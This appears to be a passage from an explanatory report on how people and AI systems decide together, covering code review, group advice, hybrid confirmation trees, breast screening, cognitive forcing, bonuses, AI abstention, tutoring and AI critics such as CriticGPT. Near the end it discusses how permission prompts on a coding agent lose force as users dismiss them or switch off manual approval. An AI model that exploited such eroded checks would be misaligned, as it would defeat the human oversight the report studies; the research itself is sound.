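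But the revert rate depends on both how many faults get through review and how often people notice them later. Suppose reviewers miss 20 serious faults in every 1,000 changes, and developers later notice and revert half of them. The revert rate is 1%. If review weakens and reviewers miss 30, but busy developers notice and revert only a third, the rate is still 1%, even though the number of faults left in the product has doubled from 10 to 20. Developers are unlikely to notice a security hole until someone exploits it, and they may never revert code that is merely hard to maintain.

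The number of reverts can also grow while their share of pull requests holds steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. Developers may also now repair faults with a new change, which an agent can write quickly, instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones, because they lacked the company's bug tracker records. Their follow-up check would also have missed faults that surfaced after two weeks or that another developer fixed.

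Even if the code was as good as before, human reviewers may not be the reason. The agents improved over the same period, and the AI reviewers may have caught mistakes that people no longer looked for. As with the lung-clot scans, a blind re-check by independent experts would help. The experts could take a random sample of changes merged before and after the increase, and count the faults in those a human had commented on, those a human had only approved, and those no human had reviewed.

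## Shared advice, similar errors and workflows that keep judgments independent

People often guard against one person's mistakes by asking a second person, as the software company did with its code reviews. The second opinion is worth less if both people took advice from the same AI, since they may be wrong about the same cases.

In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs?*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) studied this by recruiting 458 Americans online to each sort 100 pictures into ten classes. For each class, the screen showed a name, such as "Swiss mountain dog", and 13 example pictures. The researchers randomly assigned 146 people to work alone, 160 to see the class that an image-recognition network recommended, and 152 to see both the recommendation and the network's confidence in it. The network was right on 77 of the 100 pictures.

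Fügener and colleagues studied "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that the AI does not. In the 100-case example, this is the 12 cases that only the human gets right. Advice made individuals more accurate but reduced their unique human knowledge. A person's accuracy rises as long as they trade wrong answers for the AI's right ones more often than they trade right answers for its wrong ones, but each trade of the second kind loses knowledge that the AI lacked.

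People working alone were right on about 68% of the pictures, the network on 77%, and people with advice on about 80%. The average person with advice therefore achieved complementarity, meaning they did better than either people or the network alone.

### Ten people with the same adviser

Pooling several people's answers changes the result, because a group benefits from its members' differences. In *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) reused the experiment's data to simulate groups of up to ten. Their supplement gives formulas that predict a group's accuracy on a picture from the network's confidence. The table applies these formulas at 77% confidence, which assumes that the network's average confidence matched its accuracy.

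| Group size | No advice | Advice | Advice with the network's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 81% | 80% |
| 3 | 76% | 84% | 85% |
| 5 | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 7 | 84% | 83% | 87% |
| 10 | 87% | 84% | 87% |

Without advice, a group of ten did 19 points better than one person. With advice, it did only about three points better, because members tended to be wrong about the same pictures. Advised groups lost their lead over unadvised groups at a size of about six. The exact size is uncertain because the published formulas are rounded to two decimals.

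The 2021 paper describes advised groups as "far less effective" than unadvised ones, which seems too strong for a gap of three points. But the gap was much wider on pictures that were hard for the network. Where its confidence was 50%, the formulas put individuals at about 60% with or without advice, while groups of ten scored about 83% without advice and 62% with it. This matters because organisations usually save group decisions for hard cases.

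Showing people the network's confidence barely changed their individual accuracy, and Fügener, Walzner and Gupta saw no meaningful improvement from it. Judging from the table, it seems to have helped groups, though the researchers did not test this. People who saw the confidence gave less weight to wrong advice and slightly less to right advice, so they may have kept more of their own correct answers. On the pictures where the network was 50% confident, a group of ten people who saw its confidence would still have scored only about 69%.

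Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, take the loss of unique human knowledge as a sign that people may put in less effort once they have AI. This knowledge can also be lost when someone studies a picture carefully, reaches the right answer and abandons it because the AI disagrees. The 2021 paper suggests personalising the advice so that people's judgments don't all shift in the same direction, and reports that this worked well for both individuals and groups.

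Advice can also make people's work more alike when there is no right answer. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that writers who used AI suggestions wrote better stories, but the stories were more alike. Heydari cites a similar study in which designers who saw AI-generated examples tended to fixate on them. The AI's help benefits someone reading a single story, but it may leave a publisher choosing among a hundred with fewer distinct options.

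Heydari adds that taking a suggestion off the screen does not remove the ideas it has already given people. A team that wants independent judgments therefore has to collect them before anyone sees the AI's answer.

### A second person for the disagreements

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simple way to do this, called the hybrid confirmation tree.

1. A person and an AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer.
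2. If they agree, their answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's advice, and that answer decides it.

Let *h* be the accuracy of each person and *a* the accuracy of the AI, and suppose that all errors are independent. The tree can reach a right answer in three ways, and its accuracy is the sum of their probabilities:

*ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

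The table works this out for the people and AI in the 100-case example, with accuracies of 80% and 85%.

| How the tree gets the right answer | Probability | Cases in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The first person and the AI are both right | 0.80 × 0.85 | 68.0 |
| Only the first person is right, and the second person agrees | 0.80 × 0.15 × 0.80 | 9.6 |
| Only the AI is right, and the second person agrees with it | 0.20 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 13.6 |
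| Total | | 91.2 |

The tree performs better than either the person or the AI. It settles 23 of the 29 disagreements correctly without anyone having to judge whether to trust the AI. The second person only has to be good at the task.

The tree is a three-way majority vote with an AI in place of one person. Three people who are each 80% accurate would get 89.6 of 100 cases right by majority vote. This would take 232 human judgments even if the third person voted only when the first two disagreed, while the tree would take 129. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by largely the same team, found that the tree needed 28–44% fewer human judgments in six real datasets and was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than the human majority.

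The tree loses its advantage over the AI alone when the AI is much more accurate than the people. If people are right 80% of the time, the formula gives the tree a higher score only while the AI's accuracy is below about 94%. If the AI improved to 95%, as in the earlier example, the tree would score 94.4%, because the second person would overrule the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong.

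Similar errors shrink the gain too. In the version of the example with similar errors, the person and the AI disagree on only 9 of the 100 cases. A second person who settled 80% of those correctly would bring the total to about 85.2, barely above the AI's 85. Likewise, in the earlier paper's simulations, when people's answers correlated strongly with each other's and with the AI's, no combination of accuracies let the tree beat both the AI and a human majority vote. The tree did best when people's answers resembled each other's more than the AI's, a pattern Steyvers and colleagues found in their photograph experiment.

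### Ten datasets

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which AI acts as an advisor, using ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. Dermatologists judged skin lesions, and endoscopists classified growths in the bowel. Other participants looked for deepfake videos, false headlines and fake hotel reviews, judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or predicted whether offenders would be rearrested. To simulate the tree, the researchers combined the AI's answer on each case with the answers of every possible pair of unaided people.

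The tree was more accurate than people who received advice by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). It was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 points, though in four of them the individual dataset's interval includes zero.

The gain came from how the two arrangements settled disagreements. On average, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34 of 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and wrong in 13.

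| Disagreements | Settled correctly by advised people | Settled correctly by tiebreakers |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21) | 7.1 (34%) | 14.9 (71%) |
| AI wrong (13) | 10.4 (80%) | 6.1 (47%) |
| Total (34) | 17.5 | 21.0 |

Advised people settled about half of the disagreements correctly, no better than chance. They mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. Agarwal and colleagues found the same under-reliance in radiologists, who gave an AI's predictions too little weight. Tiebreakers had no first answer to defend and had not seen the AI's answer, so they supported it far more often when it was right.

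Always siding with the AI would also have settled 21 of the 34 disagreements correctly. By this rough calculation, the tree and the AI alone were each right in about 77% of cases, compared with about 74% for advised people and 69% for unaided people. The tree therefore worked better than giving people the AI's advice, but on average it did not clearly achieve complementarity. It increased the lead over the AI in datasets where advised people already had one, and narrowed the gap in those where they had done worse than the AI.

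The figure of 34% may be somewhat low. In four of the datasets, different people had worked with and without advice, so the researchers had to infer how many changed their minds. The researchers entered an acceptance rate of zero for cases where every unaided person already agreed with the AI, although there was nobody to persuade. This doesn't affect the 4.45-point gain, which comes from comparing final answers.

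Four of the datasets also included people who saw explanations from the AI, in 16 versions. The tree beat 11 of these, did about as well as two and lost to three. But in three of the 11 wins, people had seen highlighted words or examples without the AI's answer, so the tree had an advantage. The most useful comparison involves dermatologists, because they were experts working on a medical task. Adding explanations to the AI's advice did not make them more accurate, while the tree scored about three points higher.

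### When the tree does worse

The tree scored 10.4 points higher than advised people when the AI was right and 11.9 points lower when it was wrong. It scored higher overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. If those two differences stayed the same, the tree would score higher overall as long as the AI was right more than about 53% of the time. An organisation that is especially worried about the AI's mistakes might still prefer advised people, or unaided people, who outscored the tree by 17 points when the AI was wrong.

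Tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, although the formula assumes they are as accurate on disputed cases as on others. Keeping people and AI apart prevents them from copying each other but doesn't make their errors independent, because a blurry image or an unusual lesion can mislead all of them. When the first person and the AI make the same mistake, the tree accepts it with no further review.

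According to the earlier paper, an organisation can influence which mistakes the AI makes. A hospital that worries most about missed cancers could set the AI to flag more scans. If the first reader disagreed with a flag, a second reader would look at the scan, so a false alarm would often only take up some of the second reader's time.

The tree also fails when people can barely do the task. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, unaided people were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. With these figures, the formula gives the tree an accuracy of about 70%, because the second person settles disagreements almost at random, so people in this position do better to follow the AI. All three of the tree's losses to AI with explanations came from this experiment. The largest was six points, to people who saw the AI's answer and were told how accurate it was.

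Disagreements also require extra work. Berger and colleagues report that the tree needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, although their supplementary table lists 20% for the expert endoscopists. AI as advisor needs only one person per case, so part of the tree's advantage may come from using more human judgment. A fairer test would use equal human labour in both arrangements, for instance by having a second person, also advised by the AI, review the cases where the first overruled it.

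How well the tree performs also depends on who breaks the ties. In the five studies that tested the same people with and without advice, the researchers ranked participants by their unaided accuracy. The table shows how much better or worse the tree did than the first person would have done with AI advice.

| First person | Weak tiebreaker | Average tiebreaker | Strong tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
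| Weak | −1.0 | +9.3 | +17.0 |
| Average | −3.3 | +3.3 | +9.7 |
| Strong | −2.9 | +2.1 | +5.6 |

Berger and colleagues therefore suggest giving disputed cases to senior staff. A clinic could have trainees make the first judgment and ask an experienced dermatologist to settle the roughly one-third of cases in which the trainee and the AI disagree. But if the only available tiebreaker is weak, the person judging first would do better with the AI's advice.

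These results all come from a reanalysis of old experiments in which nobody used the tree workflow. The people whose answers served as tiebreaks did not know that a case was in dispute. In a real clinic they would know, and might take more care. The first person might take less care, expecting the AI and perhaps a colleague to catch any mistake. Some of the AI systems were also weak by current standards, including a simple word-counting model and the 2023 version of ChatGPT.

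The researchers hope the tree will protect people's skills, since everyone continues to judge cases without AI. This is plausible, but they cannot test it with their data because they did not follow anyone through months of work.

### One reader or two in Swedish breast screening

The MASAI trial tested a different workflow in live breast screening. It randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read each scan without AI. In the other, an AI helped decide whether each scan needed one radiologist or two, and marked suspicious findings for them.

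Like the hybrid confirmation tree, this workflow uses a second person only for some cases. It selects those cases by the AI's assessment of the scan, whereas the tree adds a second person when the first person and the AI disagree. The workflow also shows radiologists the AI's findings, so their judgments are not independent of the AI. It resembles confidence-based routing, except that at least one radiologist reads every scan.

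Sánchez gives the final results.

| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI-supported workflow found 29% more cancers (9% to 51%) and reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. Both groups had the same specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the screening correctly cleared, so the workflow did not increase false alarms.

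Interval cancers are those diagnosed between screenings, often because a woman has noticed symptoms. They are an important check on this workflow because if the AI overlooks a cancer, it may both assign the scan to a single radiologist and leave the tumour unmarked. In the eye-tracking experiment described earlier, readers searched less thoroughly in this situation. The trial found no sign that such failures outweighed the benefits. The ratio of interval cancers between the two groups was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This met the trial's standard for being no worse than double reading, but it does not establish that interval cancers fell.

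The higher sensitivity needs careful interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, or 6.4 out of about 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group. Every extra cancer found at screening therefore raises it, even one that would never have harmed the woman (overdiagnosis). The AI group had 1.4 more screen-detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers may have been ones that double reading would have found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and some may have been overdiagnosed. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

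MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can find more cancers with much less reading, but, as Heydari explains, it compares two workflows and does not establish complementarity. That would also require scores for the AI alone and for radiologists alone under comparable conditions. Because the trial had no group in which the AI made the decisions, we can't tell whether the AI alone would have found as many cancers with as few false alarms, or whether the radiologists were needed for that accuracy. The AI also both chose the number of readers and marked suspicious findings, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

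The trial also does not show what happens to radiologists' skill, because researchers counted cancers and did not test how well radiologists read without AI after years of reading with it. In a programme that adopts this workflow, radiologists read scans with the AI's marks in view, and each reads fewer scans unless the programme also employs fewer radiologists. Any loss of skill could take longer to appear than the trial lasted.

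The hybrid confirmation tree would compare better on workload in breast screening than in Berger and colleagues' comparison with AI as advisor. Standard breast screening has two radiologists read every scan, so replacing one with an AI and calling a second radiologist only when the AI and the first radiologist disagree would save work. A trial could randomly assign scans to this arrangement or to MASAI's, and measure whether radiologists find more cancers when they see the AI's marks or when they search for themselves first.

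## Interfaces that make people think before they accept an answer

The hybrid confirmation tree stops people from copying the AI by never showing them its answer. Most AI products do show the answer, and people often accept it without much thought. This can be a reasonable way to save effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, treat the decision as a matter of costs and benefits. Accepting the AI's answer costs nothing, while working out one's own takes effort. If a right answer earns a reward and a wrong one brings a penalty, a rational person accepts whenever

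AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of working out a case takes away 2. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 85% of the time does best to accept any AI that is right at least 75% of the time. Over 100 cases, accepting a 75% accurate AI leads to 10 more wrong answers, which lose 200 points, but saves 200 points of effort. The person is over-relying on the AI without making a mistake in reasoning. In a hospital, this is a problem because the doctor saves the effort but the errors harm the patient.

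The model assumes that people know both chances, and that they either accept an answer outright or work through the whole case. Under those assumptions, it suggests that designers who want more checking can make checking easier, make the effort unavoidable, or pay people to do it. They can also have the AI withhold some answers, so that people have no answer to accept in those cases.

### Explanations that persuade

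An explanation is supposed to make an AI's answer easier to check, because a person can see whether the reasons are sound. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 1,626 people recruited online. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the answer.

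Teams of people and AI were more accurate than either alone on all three tasks, but explanations did not improve their accuracy further. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People were right 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted words. Explanations written by a human expert were no better.

On the beer reviews and the logic questions, people who saw reasons for the AI's answer did better when it was right and worse when it was wrong, a difference the averages hide. For example, if a review opened with praise and ended with a complaint, and the AI highlighted only the praise, a reader could stop there and miss the complaint. But on the book reviews, explanations helped by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those cases right, so participants may have noticed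 the AI's mistakes early and learned to distrust it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried having the AI argue for the second-best answer whenever its confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but doubting it only helps someone who can then find the right answer, and the teams were not significantly more accurate.

The evidence on whether explanations reduce over-reliance is mixed. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites work in which easy-to-understand explanations reduced it, while *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) cites studies in which explanations alone did not. Both results fit the cost model, because an explanation saves effort only if checking it is easier than doing the task. An explanation that highlights praise in a text still leaves the reader to search for the complaint, but a well-chosen quotation,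 like those that helped DeepMind's fact-checkers, may be enough to settle the question.

### Deciding first, waiting or asking

Doctors and pilots have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgments. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on decisions made with an AI's help. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and replaced it with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and estimated how much carbohydrate each would save and how similar its flavour would be.

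The three forcing designs changed when people saw the suggestion.

- People made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- People waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- People saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

The researchers compared these designs with two ordinary ones, which showed the suggestion and explanation at once, and with no AI. The analysis covered 199 people, who each used two randomly chosen designs in a session of about 15 minutes. The table shows how well they picked the ingredient to remove.

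| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed. When the AI was wrong, people using these designs were still right much less often than people who hadn't seen its suggestion. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so the overall figures imply that when it was right, people were right about 72% of the time with the ordinary designs and about 67% with the forcing designs. By this rough calculation, forcing made people reject some good suggestions along with the bad ones. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment can't show which one to use.

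Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The direct comparison supports this only in part. On a five-point scale, people rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 versus 2.64). They also liked the forcing designs less (3.62 versus 3.78) and trusted the AI less when using them (3.72 versus 3.91), but those two differences were not statistically significant. The rest of the argument relies on a correlation. People who liked and trusted the AI less did better when it was wrong, but that could be because they had noticed its mistakes.

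The researchers also split participants by need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those who enjoy effort more, and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more on the complete answer, which also required the best replacement. The first group improved from 2% to 11%, while the second group's change from 3% to 6% was not significant. Forcing may therefore help people who already like to think the most, although the evidence for a difference is modest. The people who enjoy effort were also the ones who liked and trusted the forcing designs significantly less than the ordinary ones.

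### Deciding first with newer AI

Later results on having people decide before they see the AI's answer are less encouraging. Deciding first did little to help Pesapane and colleagues' radiologists or the clinicians in *From Tool to Teammate*. It can also make people cling to their own answer, as the advised participants in Berger and colleagues' ten datasets mostly did.

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players formed teams and chose AI teammates from 16 systems built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each bonus question, the players first agreed on their own answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams achieved complementarity, meaning they did better than either the players or the AI systems alone. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities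 to adopt a correct AI answer, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7% of cases.

Mutual confirmation was a bigger problem. When players started with a wrong answer and one AI teammate agreed with it, they failed to take the correct answer from the other AI 64.5% of the time. Committing to an answer first protects people from an AI that wrongly contradicts them, but not from one that makes the same mistake. When humans and AI disagreed, using the AI's confidence to pick the correct answer worked hardly better than chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and made players 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer.

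The share of wrong final answers fell from 28% to 18% over the bonus rounds. Players may have learned when to trust their AI teammates, though each round had its own theme and some themes may have been easier. No team saw the AI's answers before deciding on its own, so we can't tell from the tournament how much deciding first contributed. The organisers had also designed the questions so that humans and AI would have different strengths.

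Such designs are harder to judge in writing tasks, which have no answer key. Most research on over-reliance has used multiple-choice questions, as *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* offers a less disruptive approach than forcing. But when nobody can say which suggestions were wrong, the lower reliance it reports may mean that writers are thinking for themselves or that they are turning down good help.

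### Paying people to think about selected cases

Holstein and colleagues used their cost model to derive a bonus for people who work out the right answer themselves. In theory, a bonus equal to the effort divided by the person's chance of being right removes the incentive to over-rely on the AI. In the earlier example, the bonus would be 2 / 0.85, or about 2.4 points.

The researchers tested the idea on 180 people, using the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. Participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 pictures. For each one, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and either accepted the answer or classified the picture themselves. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three payment schemes with the same maximum payout.

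- The standard scheme paid 6 pence for every right answer.
- The fixed bonus paid 3 pence for a right answer, plus 3 pence if the person had chosen to classify the picture.
- The selective bonus paid 3 pence for a right answer, plus 6 pence for classifying the picture, but only where the AI's confidence was low.

The researchers had picked ten pictures on which people and the AI did about equally well, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which people did better.

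| Team accuracy | Standard pay | Fixed bonus | Selective bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| AI stronger | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People stronger | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| All pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |

The selective bonus raised accuracy most, by 7.4 points, on the pictures where people had the most to add. Overall accuracy rose by only one point. That is less than the first three rows suggest, probably because the researchers weighted participants differently in the separate analyses.

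The paper reports all these differences as statistically significant, which is hard to reconcile with their size. The gain where people were stronger was a quarter of a standard deviation, which would have a *p*-value of about 0.17 in an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60. The improvement in accuracy is therefore promising but needs a larger test.

The change in behaviour is much clearer. People accepted the AI's answer outright for 51% of pictures under standard pay, 20% with the selective bonus and 13% with the fixed one. But some of this independence was fake, because participants could choose to classify a picture themselves and then enter the answer the AI had just shown them. Several admitted doing so for the money. People chose to classify a picture but gave the AI's answer 17% of the time under standard pay, 32% with the selective bonus and 45% with the fixed one. Some of them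 must have reached the same answer honestly, but an employer who counted only how often staff declined to press "accept" would greatly overestimate how much they were thinking.

The selective bonus also made the work more mentally demanding, and people finished fewer pictures (23.6 on average, compared with 25.4 under standard pay). To pay people for right answers, employers would also need to learn eventually what those answers were.

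### An AI that sometimes withholds its answer

If an AI can tell when it is likely to be wrong, it can abstain, withholding its answer and leaving the decision to the person. Researchers have usually estimated the benefit of abstaining by assuming that people then decide as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states.

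The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which are treated differently. Clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI showed a score for how likely each condition was. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of wrong scores, and occasionally in place of a right one. The table covers only the conditions whose scores the AI would withhold.

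| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were correct | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians left out | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores did clear harm. Withholding them brought unneeded treatments back to about the level without AI, but clinicians still left out needed treatments as often as when they saw the wrong scores. They missed about 11 more of every 100 conditions that required treatment than they had without AI. In this illness, undertreatment may be the more dangerous error.

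When the AI showed no score for a condition, clinicians may have taken that as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't. The conditions for which the AI did show a score may also have come to mind more easily. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, the miss rate was only 2 points higher with AI than without it, compared with 13 points higher among the rest. This suggests that training might help, but the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, and the researchers had not designed the study to compare such groups.

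The test favored abstention because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so clinicians in the abstention group never saw a wrong score. A real system would let some errors through. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change from that baseline.

In longer use, abstention may also keep people listening to the AI's advice. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Participants chose an option, read advice written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and could then change their choice. For about half of them, the AI gave advice every time. For the others, it gave none on two of the middle four decisions. Nobody learned whether their choices were right.

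Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. The 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest accepted it 53% of the time if the AI had sometimes abstained and 38% of the time if it never had. The other participants accepted it slightly less often if the AI had sometimes abstained, 68% compared with 73%. The difference between the two groups' responses to abstention was statistically significant.

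On decisions where these self-rated experts had first chosen a poor option, their acceptance of constant advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session. With abstention, acceptance rose from 61% to 67%. The advice was sound throughout, so every refusal in these cases left a mistake in place. The experts who received constant advice drifted towards under-reliance, increasingly ignoring an AI that could have corrected them. If the person in the 100-case example stopped accepting the AI's advice altogether, the team would score 80, the same as the person alone, and would miss the 17 cases that only the AI gets right.

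The decline is uncertain because it comes from an exploratory analysis of 182 answers, with a *p*-value of 0.08. Experts may also have tired of needless contradiction rather than of constant advice. On two decisions where the other group got no advice, the AI recommended a second good option even to people who had already chosen a good one. Wolczynski and colleagues found no link between the number of disagreements and later acceptance, but they had few experts to test this with.

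The paper attributes the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgment, and experts did report less mental burden when the AI sometimes abstained. But the paper estimates that this relief raised their acceptance by only about 2 percentage points, out of a total gap of 15.

### A maths tutor that gives hints

An interface can also help without giving the answer. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) compared two versions of GPT-4 in maths lessons at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised on set problems and then sat an exam on similar problems without help. The practice and the exam both counted towards their grades.

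The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook, and others had a plain chat interface like ChatGPT's. The rest had a guided tutor that was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, using solutions and common mistakes supplied by teachers. The table's scores are calculated from the effects in points reported in an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

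| Students practised with | Practice score | Exam score, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Plain GPT-4 | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guided tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Students with plain GPT-4 scored 48% higher in practice than those with only books, but 17% lower in the exam. The guided tutor avoided that harm. It raised practice scores by 127% but made no measurable difference to exam scores compared with books alone.

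The most common message to plain GPT-4 was "What is the answer?", and its answers were right only 51% of the time. These errors lowered practice scores considerably. However, students did not do clearly worse in the exam on the types of problem where GPT-4 had most often made reasoning errors. Bastani and colleagues therefore think students did worse in the exam mainly because they had copied answers instead of working through the problems. A more accurate model would not necessarily fix this, and might make copying more tempting.

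Students who used plain GPT-4 did not think they had learned less, and those who used the guided tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. A school that chose between the two by asking students or looking at practice scores would therefore miss the harm. The experiment can't show which safeguard mattered, because the guided tutor both withheld answers and had correct solutions to work from, while plain GPT-4 had neither safeguard.

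### Whether the effects last and whether people put up with them

None of these experiments shows that a forcing design, a bonus or an abstaining AI still reduces over-reliance in a later session. Buçinca's participants worked for about 15 minutes, Holstein's for five, and Jabbour's clinicians treated nine patients. Wolczynski and colleagues measured change over time, but only across eight decisions in a quarter of an hour. The school experiment ran over four sessions, but each exam came right after the practice, so it measured what students had learned that day. Alp Sungu, one of its researchers, told Dolan (2026) in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that much more work is still needed on long-term learning.

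Forcing people to think may become less effective with repetition. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists an extra click among the ways to slow people down at critical moments. A coding agent's permission prompt requires such a click, and Anthropic's testers rejected dangerous commands less often after they had seen many prompts. People learn to dismiss interruptions that rarely reveal a problem. Bonuses may stay effective for longer because the reward continues, but people also have more time to learn how to earn it without thinking.

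These studies also don't show whether people would keep using a design they find tiresome, because participants couldn't switch it off and were earning money or grades. Buçinca and colleagues expect users to resist such designs. The closest evidence from a real product fits that expectation, since experienced users of Claude Code turned off manual approval more often than new users did, though they may have had good reason to. A company that competes for users has little incentive to restore steps that slow them down.

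Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think only in the few cases where doing so is likely to change the decision. The selective bonus follows the same principle, as does abstention if the AI withholds answers in the right cases. All three depend on knowing in advance where the AI is likely to be wrong. In Xu and colleagues' study, the model was as confident in its mistakes as in its correct judgments on the questions about deceptive AI behaviour, so a design that relied on its confidence would interrupt people at the wrong moments.

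## AI systems that criticise and debate

Designers can have an AI look for faults in every case, instead of interrupting people in selected cases, so that the AI can raise objections even when the person is tired or trusting.

Suppose an AI tells a doctor that a patient has pneumonia. A critic is an AI that reads this answer and points out problems, such as a blood test that doesn't fit the diagnosis. In a debate, one AI argues for pneumonia and another for heart failure, and the doctor decides between them. Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, a devil's advocate argues against whatever the doctor currently believes, wherever that belief came from.

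### Bugs planted in ChatGPT's code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT quotes a passage from an answer and explains the problem. In one example, a user wanted a function that would open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters, and CriticGPT pointed out that this would also allow files in a folder called "/safedir2".

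To train and test a critic, researchers need to know where the faults are, so OpenAI paid contractors to plant them.

1. A contractor edited ChatGPT's code to add a subtle bug, and described the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this.
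3. Contractors compared four critiques of the same code without knowing who had written them. They rated each from 1 to 7 on qualities such as whether it caught the planted bug, covered every serious problem and avoided invented or trivial ones.
4. OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT with RLHF, much as it had trained ChatGPT.

The planted bug gave raters something definite to look for. Without it, they would often have had to judge obscure claims about code they didn't fully understand.

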